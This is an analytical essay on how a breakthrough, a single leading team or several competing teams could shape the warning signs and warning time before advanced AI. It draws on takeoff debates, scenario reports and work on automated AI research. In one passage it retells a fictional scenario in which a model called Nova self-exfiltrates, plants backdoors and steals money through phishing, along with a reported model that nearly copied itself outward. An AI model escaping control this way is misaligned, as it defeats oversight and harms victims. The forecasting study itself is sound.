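# Breakthrough, One Leading Team or Many: How the Path to Advanced AI Shapes the Warning Signs

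## Three paths to advanced AI and what counts as a warning sign

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work, including AI research. Many authors call roughly the same thing artificial general intelligence (AGI), and use superintelligence for systems well beyond it. There are three broad accounts of how advanced AI could arrive. On the breakthrough path, one advance raises AI capability far above the earlier trend. On the single-team path, one company or government project develops advanced AI well ahead of the others. On the many-team path, several projects develop it within a short time of each other.

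The path to advanced AI can affect which warning signs people outside the laboratories see and how long they have to act on them, which may be weeks or years. For example, a project that pulls ahead in secret leaves different signs from five companies that overtake each other in public.

### Jump size and lead

The three paths are not mutually exclusive, because they describe two separate things. "Breakthrough" describes only the size of the decisive jump, while "single-team" and "many-team" describe only how far ahead the team that makes it is.

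Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that yields, in one step, what ten more years of ordinary progress would have yielded. The jump is ten years. If a rival can reproduce the method in three months, the lead is three months. Both figures come in units of time, which makes them easy to mix up, but the ten years measure progress at the old rate and the three months are months on the calendar. Any combination is possible in principle:

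| | One team far ahead | Several teams close together |
|---|---|---|
| **Large jump** | A team makes a discovery and keeps it secret | A discovery spreads within months through leaks, papers or departing staff |
| **Steady progress** | A team adds one small advantage to another until rivals trail by a year or more | Several teams trade the lead, each model a little better than the last |

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote the five scenarios in *The future of AI* for policymakers. The scenarios differ on two separate questions, speed (whether automated AI research drives rapid growth or progress levels off) and concentration (whether one actor dominates or several compete). In *Plateau*, AI runs into technical limits and settles into narrow uses. In *Big AI*, a handful of American companies sell capable agents and lock in their customers. In *Diplomacy*, an accident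 pushes governments to cooperate. In *Arms race*, the United States and China compete. In *Take-off*, AI systems take over most of the research that improves AI. Each scenario has two endings.

The speed of AI progress is closely related to the size of its jumps, but the two are different. *Take-off*, the fastest of the five scenarios, has an early jump in February 2026, when new agents master complex software design, which people had thought was a decade away from automation. The scenario then reaches superintelligence through steep, compounding progress rather than another jump. AI agents raise the overall pace of innovation at the leading American labs by half in 2026, triple the pace of research at the two front-runners in 2027, and run nearly all of that research by the summer of 2028. *Plateau*, the slowest scenario, can also include a jump. In one ending, a fictional company called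 FrontierAI gambles on a new training approach and five times the computing power of any public model. The resulting agent stays reliable over much longer tasks, though it falls well short of advanced AI. Rivals then poach FrontierAI's researchers, and four months later a competitor has a model to match.

Concentration also differs from lead. In *Big AI*, three companies are roughly level, two more follow closely, and Chinese firms trail by more than a year. Five firms hold nearly all the power, but none is far ahead of the other four, so the scenario is on the many-team path even if the market looks narrow to a customer. Leads can also change. In *Arms race*, Chinese intelligence steals the weights (the trained parameters) of several American models in 2027, and China catches up by June, then falls behind again because it lacks infrastructure and practical know-how.

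Özcan, Juijn and colleagues concede in *Advanced AI* (2025), the full text of the same scenarios, that neither axis has a precise definition. The Centre for Future Generations is more exact in its methodology, which defines a clear front-runner as a developer at least one year ahead of its competitors, and a discontinuous take-off as a move from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. These are separate parameters in a list of 25, and the nine used to build the scenarios include the first but not the second. The one-year threshold is a convention, and a lead of that length means more when research is fast. If AI triples the pace of research, a developer one year ahead holds what would once have been three years of progress. The Centre chose not to assign likelihoods, so its scenarios can help a reader see how events might fit together but not which path is likely.

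### Where the question comes from

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in late 2008, in blog posts that make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that spends millions on a set of tools that improve one another. It keeps nearly all the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

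Hanson's own test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and who in 1968 showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart's team was surely as well placed as any to pull far ahead of everyone else in technology, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the debate, compares the process Hanson had in mind to the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

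Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools were the wrong comparison. He focused on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement, and on how early wins make later ones easier. He credited these two factors with the rise of human brains over everything else on Earth, and thought Engelbart failed because both were weak in his case. He thought both would be strong in an AI that rewrites itself.

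Yudkowsky accepted every item on Hanson's list of factors that affect how much better the best competitor is than the rest. One was "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices. Another was information leaks, which narrow the gap because rivals copy the best. Lumpiness mainly affects the size of the jump and leaks mainly affect the lead, so the list already included factors relevant to both questions, even though the debate mostly treated the two together.

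The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the single-project scenario most fully in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts, a research group, lists his takeoff durations as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months to years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. A project that went through a takeoff alone might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals.

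Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the opposing case in *Takeoff speeds (Christiano, 2018)*. He argued that it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than to do the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds the real one, and the slightly worse one will already have transformed the world. AI Impacts also reports his test for a slow takeoff, which is that world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would require growth of about 19 per cent a year over those four years, far above the world economy's usual few per cent.

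Each side combined a position on the jump with a position on the lead. Christiano explained his reason for linking them in the comments under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book. He agreed that very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but without such change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, denied that the link is so tight. He argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that more gradual change could also give one project such an advantage, though he acknowledged that his argument rested on analogy with historical cases. RAND, an American research organisation, has since put the disagreement in economic terms: rivals may invest and imitate until an early lead erodes, or the leader may find a way to make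 its position permanent. Jump size and lead are logically separate, but how closely they go together in practice is still disputed.

### Signs, shots and alarms

A warning sign is anything observable, such as a test score or a building permit, that should raise one's estimate that advanced AI, or a serious danger from it, is near. Warning shots are a narrower category of harmful or nearly harmful incidents, short of catastrophe, that reveal a larger danger. A fire alarm is a signal that, whatever its value as evidence, makes it common knowledge that acting now is reasonable, because everyone sees it and knows that everyone else has seen it. Yudkowsky has claimed that AGI will have no fire alarm. Grace (2021) takes him to mean that no future development will make open alarm about AGI socially acceptable instead of embarrassing.

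The *Diplomacy* scenario contains all three. The warning sign comes in 2026, when a safety-minded company publishes a paper showing that one of its models developed power-seeking tendencies and nearly copied itself to an outside server. The paper alarms technical experts, but policymakers barely notice it. Late in 2027 another company's model, Nova, escapes. It copies itself to rented servers and raises about $140,000, mainly through phishing and by draining cryptocurrency wallets, before the company and the American military's cyber command shut it down. The Centre for Future Generations calls this a warning shot. It is also a fire alarm, since within weeks AI safety is at the top of diplomatic agendas and even sceptics concede that something has changed. The paper had described much the same danger a year earlier, but without prompting a reaction that everyone could see.

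This is fiction, and a warning shot may not go so well. In *Take-off*, terrorists use an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) to design a virus, and a few people die before a lockdown contains it. Governments respond mostly with biosecurity measures, including controls on biology labs, wastewater monitoring and faster vaccines. The warning shot also comes late, because AI systems are running entire organisations by the following year.

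### How work inside a laboratory becomes visible

Outsiders rarely observe capability directly. They see its traces, through seven main channels.

| Channel | What outsiders can see | Why it may fail them |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and computing power | Construction sites, chip purchases, electricity demand | Equally large training runs can give very different results; satellites miss small or underground sites |
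| Hiring | Pay offers, moves between firms, researchers who fall silent online | Silence has ordinary explanations as well |
| Publications | Papers, safety findings, downloadable models | A laboratory can stop publishing when its results become most important |
| Internal use | Figures that laboratories volunteer, private demonstrations, accounts from staff | The laboratory holds the data and has reasons to keep it |
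| Releases | Public models and their test scores | The best internal model may be months ahead |
| Incidents | Thefts, break-ins and odd behaviour that investigators trace to a model | Harm has often begun by then |
| Insiders who speak | Leaks, resignations, testimony | Employers can retaliate, and outsiders struggle to check the story |

The same kind of project can be obvious in one country and nearly invisible in another. In *Arms race*, satellite images of vast building works in Hubei and the sudden silence of well-known Chinese researchers on social media reveal China's state programme. The concurrent American programme is restricted to 200 trusted people, while the companies tell other staff vague lies and deny everything in public. It is exposed because European intelligence discovers it and the president of the European Commission hints at it in a speech.

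Computing power is the easiest of these traces to measure, but it is a limited guide to which path AI is on. In the Centre for Future Generations' projections, the largest training runs initially grow 2.5-fold a year in *Plateau* and 3.5-fold a year in *Take-off*. After one year at those rates, the largest runs in *Take-off* would be only 1.4 times the size of those in *Plateau*. An outsider working from estimates could easily miss that difference, even though progress is stalling in *Plateau* and heading for superintelligence in *Take-off*. The Centre also warns that training runs in slow-progress scenarios may be about as large as in the others.

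Internal use has the opposite problem. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) identify how much AI speeds up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains and possible discontinuities. Only the laboratories can measure this well, and they may be reluctant to, because a laboratory that shares such figures when others do not may help its rivals and attract regulators. Sarma and colleagues expect outsiders who try to infer the figure from indirect signals to do much worse, and they recommend combining several imperfect indicators instead of waiting for a decisive one.

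### The arithmetic of warning time

A warning sign is useful only if it leaves time to act. Whether it does depends on how long after the first internal sign action can still work, how long outsiders take to learn of the sign, and how long they need to respond.

*Warning time = time from first internal sign to danger − delay before outsiders learn of it*

If a danger arrives nine months after the first internal sign, and outsiders learn of the sign six months late, they have three months to respond. A two-month response would finish with a month to spare, but a four-month response would finish a month too late, and the warning would not have helped even though it was accurate. Shortening the delay by a month gains as much time as shortening the response by a month.

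The laboratory's own staff can see the sign at once, so they have the full nine months if they notice it. Nova, for example, planted backdoors months before its developer knew of them, and later used them. A government that tests models before release has a warning time somewhere in between.

If research ran twice as fast, the danger would follow the sign in four and a half months. With the same six-month delay, outsiders would learn of the sign six weeks after the danger arrived. Delays of that length are realistic. In *Take-off*, FrontierAI releases an open model and announces that it has reached AGI, but the model is already five months out of date. A yearly assessment adds an average delay of six months even before anyone reads it, and Sarma and colleagues warn that annual reviews will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. The Centre for Future Generations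 defines a discontinuous take-off as one with less than a month between half-automated research and superintelligence, so even a four-week delay would use up all the warning time.

Roughly speaking, a larger jump shortens the time to danger, and secrecy around a leading team lengthens the delay. But a long lead can also help, because a government has fewer teams to deal with, and a team with no close rivals has time to stop and work on safety, though it may choose not to.

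None of these durations is known in advance, and the response time depends heavily on the response. In *Diplomacy*, the American president asks companies to pause deployment within months of Nova's escape. The agreement with China to restrict releases takes more than a year, and the licensing treaty takes about four years. Three months of warning might be enough for the request but would be far too little for the treaty, unless most of the work on it had already been done. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to write contingency plans early and reassess them when observable triggers occur, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. If such preparation cuts a four-month response to two, the outsiders in the nine-month example are a month early instead of a month late.

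## A sudden breakthrough: how likely it is and what would precede it

A large jump in AI ability leaves little time between the first sign of danger and the danger itself. How worrying this is depends on how often technologies make large jumps and whether AI is likely to behave like other technologies. AI Impacts' 2018 *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* addresses both questions.

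### How rare large jumps are

AI Impacts calls an advance discontinuous when it pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend, and expresses the size of the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if the best chess programs improved by 50 rating points a year and a new one appeared 250 points above the trend, the jump would be five years. A real jump of a bit over five years occurred in 2007 in the SSDF records, a Swedish ranking of chess programs.

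The result depends on what one chooses to measure and on how one extends the old trend, which AI Impacts does by judgment. For example, the number of scooters of a new brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which this method would count as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts excludes such first entries, as well as contrived measures and those that nobody was trying to improve.

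With these exclusions, jumps of more than about ten years are rare. In a survey that was still under way, AI Impacts had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases. The ones it had documented involved nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes, and the chess jump would not have qualified. Of the documented technologies, only nuclear weapons were arguably very important, so the most important technologies don't obviously tend to make the largest jumps. Calculating a rate would also require the number of trends searched and the years each one covers, but the count still suggests a low starting estimate for any particular technology.

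Even the nuclear case is ambiguous, because explosive power leapt per kilogram but not obviously per dollar. AI Impacts' theory is that people invest more in reaching a threshold when the reward is large, which smooths the value they get for their money even where the technical measure jumps. For example, if guns became a hundred times more useful once bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price. The argument is theoretical, and AI Impacts does not know how well the evidence supports it.

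### Reasons AI might be an exception

Intelligence might rest on one simple algorithm. Researchers could then find most of it in a single step, and the step would be huge because the result is so valuable. Evolution seems to have found intelligence fairly quickly, which supports this idea, and some people think that the kinds of thinking needed to play the board game Go are most of what a large class of intellectual work requires. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things before, and large jumps were still rare. Anyone who thinks intelligence is simpler than all of those inventions needs a separate reason to think so. Deep learning may also already be the algorithm, in which case the remaining progress would come mostly from adding hardware, which one would normally expect to be gradual.

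Another argument for a sudden breakthrough compares humans with chimpanzees. The two are close in evolutionary time but very far apart in what they achieve, so perhaps a small change in design made an enormous difference, and AI research could find a similar change near human level. But evolution was selecting for short-term physical and social success, and it is unclear that early humans were so far ahead of other hominids at that. AI developers are aiming directly at the things humans are good at, so they would probably build something humanlike but somewhat worse first. Human success may also owe more to language, which lets a group keep what its members discover, than to a leap in individual brainpower.

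A variant of the ape argument holds that if bigger brains alone explain the difference between humans and other apes, more hardware might bring outsized gains in AI too. AI Impacts answers that developers would then already be using as much hardware as they could, rather than leaving such a cheap improvement until the end.

The remaining argument for a sudden breakthrough is feedback. Human brains produce nearly all technology but do not improve much themselves, whereas AI systems could help design better AI systems. This would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, but if the steps sped up enough, outsiders could hardly tell the difference. AI Impacts replied that positive feedback is common but very rarely runs fast enough and far enough to dominate anything. It wanted either a strong reason to expect this loop to be unusual or a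 quantitative model that predicted very fast growth.

All these replies rely on the same low base rate. They put the burden of proof on whoever expects a jump, but do not show that AI is ordinary. AI Impacts considers the question open and named findings that would change its mind. One was good evidence that intelligence is an unusually simple innovation, together with evidence that very simple innovations tend to cause jumps.

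### Byrnes's case for a small group with a new paradigm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on the safety of brain-like AI, tries to supply the missing reason in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). "Foom" is slang for AI going from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. Byrnes assumes that large language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. Much of the post depends on this assumption, but he does not argue for it there.

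If language models are the wrong kind of algorithm, the human brain shows that a better kind exists. Byrnes thinks the cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million units with roughly six layers each. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with no change to that design. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" still to be found, since nobody knows how the cortex works.

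He expects the new paradigm to need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level system at human speed, and could even train it from scratch. The training would take less than a thousandth of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. In practice, he thinks researchers would use something like ten data-centre chips, which would still be cheap, easy to get and almost impossible to track.

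Byrnes's most important claim for warning time is that 0 to 30 person-years of research would remain once the paradigm first does something impressive. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. The difference comes from how the systems learn. Language models imitate human text, so they become useful early but are then, in his view, limited by what people already know. A brain-like system has to work everything out for itself, so by the time it can do anything that language models cannot already do more cheaply, it is nearly finished. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to get it far beyond that.

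On Byrnes's account, at most two years would separate "seemingly irrelevant" AI from superintelligence, and a single training run could pass both points in the same week. He expects no public release in between and perhaps hardly any use inside the developer's organisation. Once the method became known, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, so knowing the location of every large data centre would help governments only slightly. He guesses that the paradigm is 5 to 25 years away, without much confidence.

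Byrnes admits that very profitable technologies rarely arrive suddenly, many years after they became possible. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. But companies were not spending billions of dollars a year to invent wheeled suitcases, as they are to develop AI. His stronger argument is that the brain proves a very capable and efficient learning system is possible, though this doesn't prove that people will find all of it at once.

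### The replies to Byrnes

The replies beneath *Foom & Doom 1* focus on that gap. In the most detailed one, the commenter applies Christiano's point that a slightly worse version usually comes first. The commenter argues that before anyone has the full paradigm, someone will have a weaker and less efficient form of it, and will probably run it on a very large cluster because it will first become viable at that scale. The commenter expects a system that automates big chunks of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A simple core also does not guarantee a short project. Modern language models took many years of research, even though a 30-page guide could convey their core.

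A related point, credited to AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is that developers could combine the new method with language models, so that its gains would partly blend into existing trends. Byrnes doubts that the combination would help. He thinks a module that made a person repeat whatever she heard in the same context would get in the way of her understanding. The reply is that developers need only find some use for human data, and they have strong reasons to look for one.

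Games offer a little evidence for both sides. One version of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned from self-play, went from roughly the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best human between hours 15 and 40 of a training run, which looks like a leap. But the commenter estimates that going from a skilled human to a strongly superhuman player would take 30 to 300 times more computing power if developers sized each system properly. How quickly a laboratory could make that increase depends on the computing power already available. A laboratory that had to build the extra capacity might need years, while one that discovered the method on ten chips and had access to a half-idle data centre could multiply its computing power by 300 in an afternoon.

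Another commenter points out that evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful when it appears. The brain's algorithm should therefore consist of many parts, perhaps twenty, that each help on their own, and researchers who had found only some of them would have a weaker or very expensive AI. The commenter grants that one part could still account for most of the value. Someone else observes that copying differs from evolving, since a person who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may get nothing to work until the last piece is in place. Byrnes answers that an AI with only some of the parts would not yet be impressive by his standard, which is doing things that language models cannot. This makes his claim hard to test in advance, because any partial success that language models can match does not count against it.

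One sceptic put the chance that a small team with fewer than 32 top-end chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of every better-resourced group, at about 3 per cent. This assumes that governments have not held the other groups back. The same commenter gave about 10 per cent to a sudden jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20 per cent to such a jump at any point before extreme superintelligence. These are one person's loosely held estimates. They make a large jump several times more likely than a small team's leap to superintelligence, and well-funded laboratories could make a large jump too.

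Byrnes has not changed his mind since. In 2026 he studied efficiency gains in language models and concluded that the long series of improvements came from the models' dependence on data and computing power, so a brain-like system would not need to repeat it. He did stop predicting that language models would "plateau", and conceded that he would not have expected them to become as powerful as they had. He now expects them to keep improving but still lack the human ability to build new concepts on top of other new concepts indefinitely. He sees them as one more helpful tool in the search for the next paradigm, like a software library or a search engine, but there is now some evidence against that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the AI company Anthropic of how well its models and human researchers make decisions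 in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. This does not show that the models could sustain centuries of open-ended invention, but they are making research decisions, which a search engine does not do.

### Continuity in inputs, not in calendar time

Google DeepMind plans on the opposite assumption. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) rely on what they call approximate continuity, which roughly means that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually.

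Approximate continuity does not limit how fast capabilities improve over calendar time. Suppose a laboratory's models improve by one step each time its total inputs double. If the inputs double once a year, the models improve by one step a year. If AI systems take over the research and the inputs double every month, the models improve by twelve steps a year. The relation between inputs and capability is the same and approximate continuity holds in both cases, but an outside body that tested models once a year would see a twelve-step leap in the second. Shah and colleagues consider this kind of runaway acceleration plausible and list it as a separate assumption.

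Continuity matters to them because they rely on trying safety methods on each generation of models and correcting what fails before the next. They think a major unforeseen problem would be very likely if a developer went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete. If progress is continuous, they need to prepare only for the capabilities that could appear over the next several increases in scale.

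Shah and colleagues support the assumption by observing that AI progress does not appear to be so discontinuous. This is reasonable evidence about the current paradigm, interpreted broadly, to which they restrict their approach. It is much weaker evidence about Byrnes's scenario, in which the inputs hardly change. The same few researchers use the same few chips, and capability leaps because the old relation between computing power and performance no longer holds. So the disagreement is more about whether the next important idea will be of the same kind as the previous ones than about how smooth progress has been.

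### Ideas that look modest until they are large

The history of language models shows what a major new idea has looked like so far. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the gain came from. They removed or replaced one innovation at a time in small models and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and all the innovations they tested together accounted for less than a factor of ten at small scale.

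Most of what was missing appeared at larger scale, in a comparison of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the previous standard. A tenfold gain here means that the Transformer needs a tenth of the LSTM's computing power for the same result.

| Scale of the comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Small models, easy performance target | 7.9 times |
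| Small models, harder performance target | 29 times |
| Computing budgets of 2017 | About 77 times |
| Computing budgets of 2023 | 352 times |

The last figure is for an early version of the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a further 3.7-fold gain from a later change in how developers divide computing power between model size and training data. On a logarithmic scale, these two innovations make up 88 per cent of the progress they can account for. These estimates are uncertain because their largest models had only 29 million parameters and the figure for 2023 comes from extending fitted curves a very long way. The LSTM might also have done better with more careful tuning at each size.

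If the pattern holds, it explains how people could see a breakthrough without recognizing it. Suppose an idea halves the computing power needed in a small test of 10¹⁶ operations, and its gain doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. It would look like one more minor improvement in the small test, but at 10²² operations it would cut the computing power needed by a factor of 128. Gundlach and colleagues add that some ideas might even make small models worse and large ones better, and a laboratory that screens ideas in small tests would discard those. The inventors may not know how valuable their idea is, so they would have little reason to keep it secret.

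The same pattern makes this sort of breakthrough depend on computing power. To discover that an idea is special, a team has to try it at several sizes, and to benefit fully it has to train at the largest. Only organisations with big clusters can do that. Such clusters are among the easier things for outsiders to observe, but outsiders cannot easily tell which idea is running on them. According to one estimate, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs, so a test at a tenth of full scale would need no new construction.

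By AI Impacts' measure, the Transformer was a jump of roughly three years, or fewer if one also counts the ordinary improvement in algorithms. Computing budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, so it would take about three years of that growth to match the Transformer's 77-fold gain at 2017 scale. The most important architectural idea of the period therefore falls well short of a ten-year discontinuity, and its value kept growing for years as budgets rose. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms is more punctuated than smooth trends suggest, with long stretches of refinement between rare changes of architecture. Those changes have nevertheless been small enough for the rest of the field to absorb.

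Better algorithms helped researchers with little computing power much less over the same decade. At 10¹⁶ operations, the gain may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give from hardware over ten years. This counts against a breakthrough on a handful of chips, at least within the current paradigm. Byrnes can reply that nearly everyone was working on methods meant for large clusters.

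### What happens when AI does the research

Cunningham and colleagues built the kind of quantitative model of feedback that AI Impacts had asked for. In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms. Working against this, good ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates by itself if the growth rate keeps rising even with no additional people or computing power, which happens when

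*return to research × boost to research from capability × boost to capability from better algorithms > 1*

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that scale, the boost to capability from better algorithms is about 6.5. The remaining term, the proportional gain in AI research productivity from each additional ECI point, therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

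The current figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Engineers surveyed for the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview estimated that AI made them about four times as fast, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even a fourfold speed-up over 16 points is only 9 per cent a point. At 15 per cent a point, the speed-up would have been more than ninefold.

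This is only partly reassuring, because the threshold depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, across the whole process of building a model, grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that figure is used and research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, below the observed 9 per cent. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and effort probably is growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the 9 per cent to rise, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

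Crossing the threshold could start an explosion that later stalls. They think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of model training more than others, which would produce growth spurts. Suppose that training depends on two processes and AI speeds up only one of them. Progress surges until the other process accounts for nearly all the cost, then stalls. Some components are also close to their limits. If a piece of low-level code already runs at 50 per cent efficiency, automated work can at most double its efficiency.

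AI may improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, while broader abilities lag behind. The public could then see striking results in a few fields and little change elsewhere. However, a narrow system that is good enough at optimisation might discover a much more efficient way of learning, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

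Even a real leap in algorithms might not produce an immediate leap in capability. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues take the finding about scale to its extreme with the formula *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* the quality of the algorithms and *T* the computing power used for training. If *A* and *T* are both 100, *C* is 10,000. If automated researchers then raise *A* to 1,000 overnight, *C* stays at 10,000, because there is too little computing power to use the better algorithms. If *T* then doubles to 200, *C* rises to 40,000. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, and at that pace it would take about a year and a half to catch up with the tenfold improvement in algorithms. Capability would climb steeply during that time, at a pace set by the supply of chips.

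Cunningham and colleagues also mention that the dependence on scale may have arisen because laboratories were busy scaling up, and so found methods that work at large scale. If so, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look elsewhere and find methods that work well at small scale. The need for computing power would then offer the least protection against a sudden breakthrough when AI had taken over the research.

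### What each kind of breakthrough would leave behind

A new paradigm that needs little computing power would probably leave a public trail that few people recognised. Byrnes expects researchers to start by playing with toy models and posting papers and code. He thinks that shortly before superintelligence the method might look like probabilistic programming does today, a niche field with some enthusiasts, a few benchmark wins and a few commercial uses. Many research fields fit that description, and almost none of them will produce a breakthrough. Stronger signs would be a system that learns a new skill from very little experience, or one that beats language models at something their training data does not cover while using a tiny fraction of their computing power. If a promising group then stopped publishing, that would be slight further evidence. The work would not require large construction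 projects that outsiders could photograph. Statistical tests for a break in the trend would not help much either, because the method would hardly appear on the usual benchmarks until it was nearly complete.

If the replies to Byrnes are right, an awkward and expensive early version, perhaps attached to a language model and running on a large cluster, would also appear a year or more before the cheap one. Much of the practical difference between the two views depends on whether it does, because governments and rival laboratories could test this early version. Without it, they might have only weeks to respond, and would have to do most of the useful preparation while the method still looked unimportant.

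An idea that needs scale would leave evidence over a longer period. A paper would report a modest gain, and the same researchers or others would repeat the test with larger models and find a larger gain each time. A company with a big cluster would then commit a major training run to the idea. The best early sign is a gain that grows with model size, since the gain in any one test may look ordinary. Outsiders can check this themselves. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage with models small enough for a university to train, though they did so years later and already knew which idea to examine. A public laboratory that routinely tested new architectures at four or five sizes might catch the next one earlier. It would miss ideas that a company never published and ideas that help only at sizes larger than it could afford to train.

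Acceleration through automated research would show up first inside the companies. The most informative figures would be the gain in research productivity from each new model, the share of research computing that goes to AI agents, and the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to measure and publish such figures. There is almost no public data on spending on AI agents. Outsiders would notice shorter intervals between comparable improvements, most likely in coding and mathematics first. A few fast months would not be enough to distinguish this acceleration from a growth spurt that later stalled. Orders for the chips and electricity needed to exploit better algorithms would come later and be easier to see.

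One of these kinds of breakthrough can also lead to another. Automated researchers might find the paradigm needing little compute that people had missed. The warning signs would then mislead outsiders, who would see research speeding up at a few large companies and reasonably watch those companies' data centres for the next step, even though it no longer required one.

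## How a leading team's advantage grows or shrinks

A team that gets ahead, through a breakthrough or steady work, may not stay ahead. Rivals narrow the lead by copying the team's methods and hiring its staff, while the team can widen it by using its better systems for the next round of research. If the lead grows, governments may face one project that no longer needs anyone's cooperation, but if it shrinks, they will have to deal with several projects at once.

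### A decisive lead without a breakthrough

In 2019, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave a chance of at least 30 per cent that a single AI project would become able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, whether or not it chose to use that ability.

He first argued that at several points in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier, so a 30-year lead would have been decisive. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could have shot down planes 30 years older until they ran out of ammunition. No country ever got 30 years ahead, because a few great powers advanced together and kept one another in check. But if progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years, or even four months, should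 be as decisive as 30 years were then, and technology companies often have leads that long.

Kokotajlo used a toy model to argue that a project could pull far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, contrary to a common objection. In the model, every project can use all public innovations plus any it has kept to itself. Suppose the world publishes 100 ideas a year, and the leading project makes five more that it keeps secret while its nearest rival does the same with three. The leader makes only a small share of all discoveries, but its lead over the rival grows by two ideas every year.

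To keep its advantage, the leader has to keep hoarding its innovations, which has been hard to do in the past. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thinks a company leaks much less than a whole economy. He also expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research does, because they depend on people and institutions that change slowly. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. The leader also wouldn't have to sell its innovations to survive. DeepMind, for example, had never made a profit at the time, and its parent company covered the losses.

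In his scenario, the leader starts a year ahead and leaks cut the lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress, but his own multipliers give 5 to 50 years. Research would have to run about 60 times faster than it did in the Industrial Revolution for six months to equal 30 years of that progress.

### Ideas and months

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he wrote that he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time.

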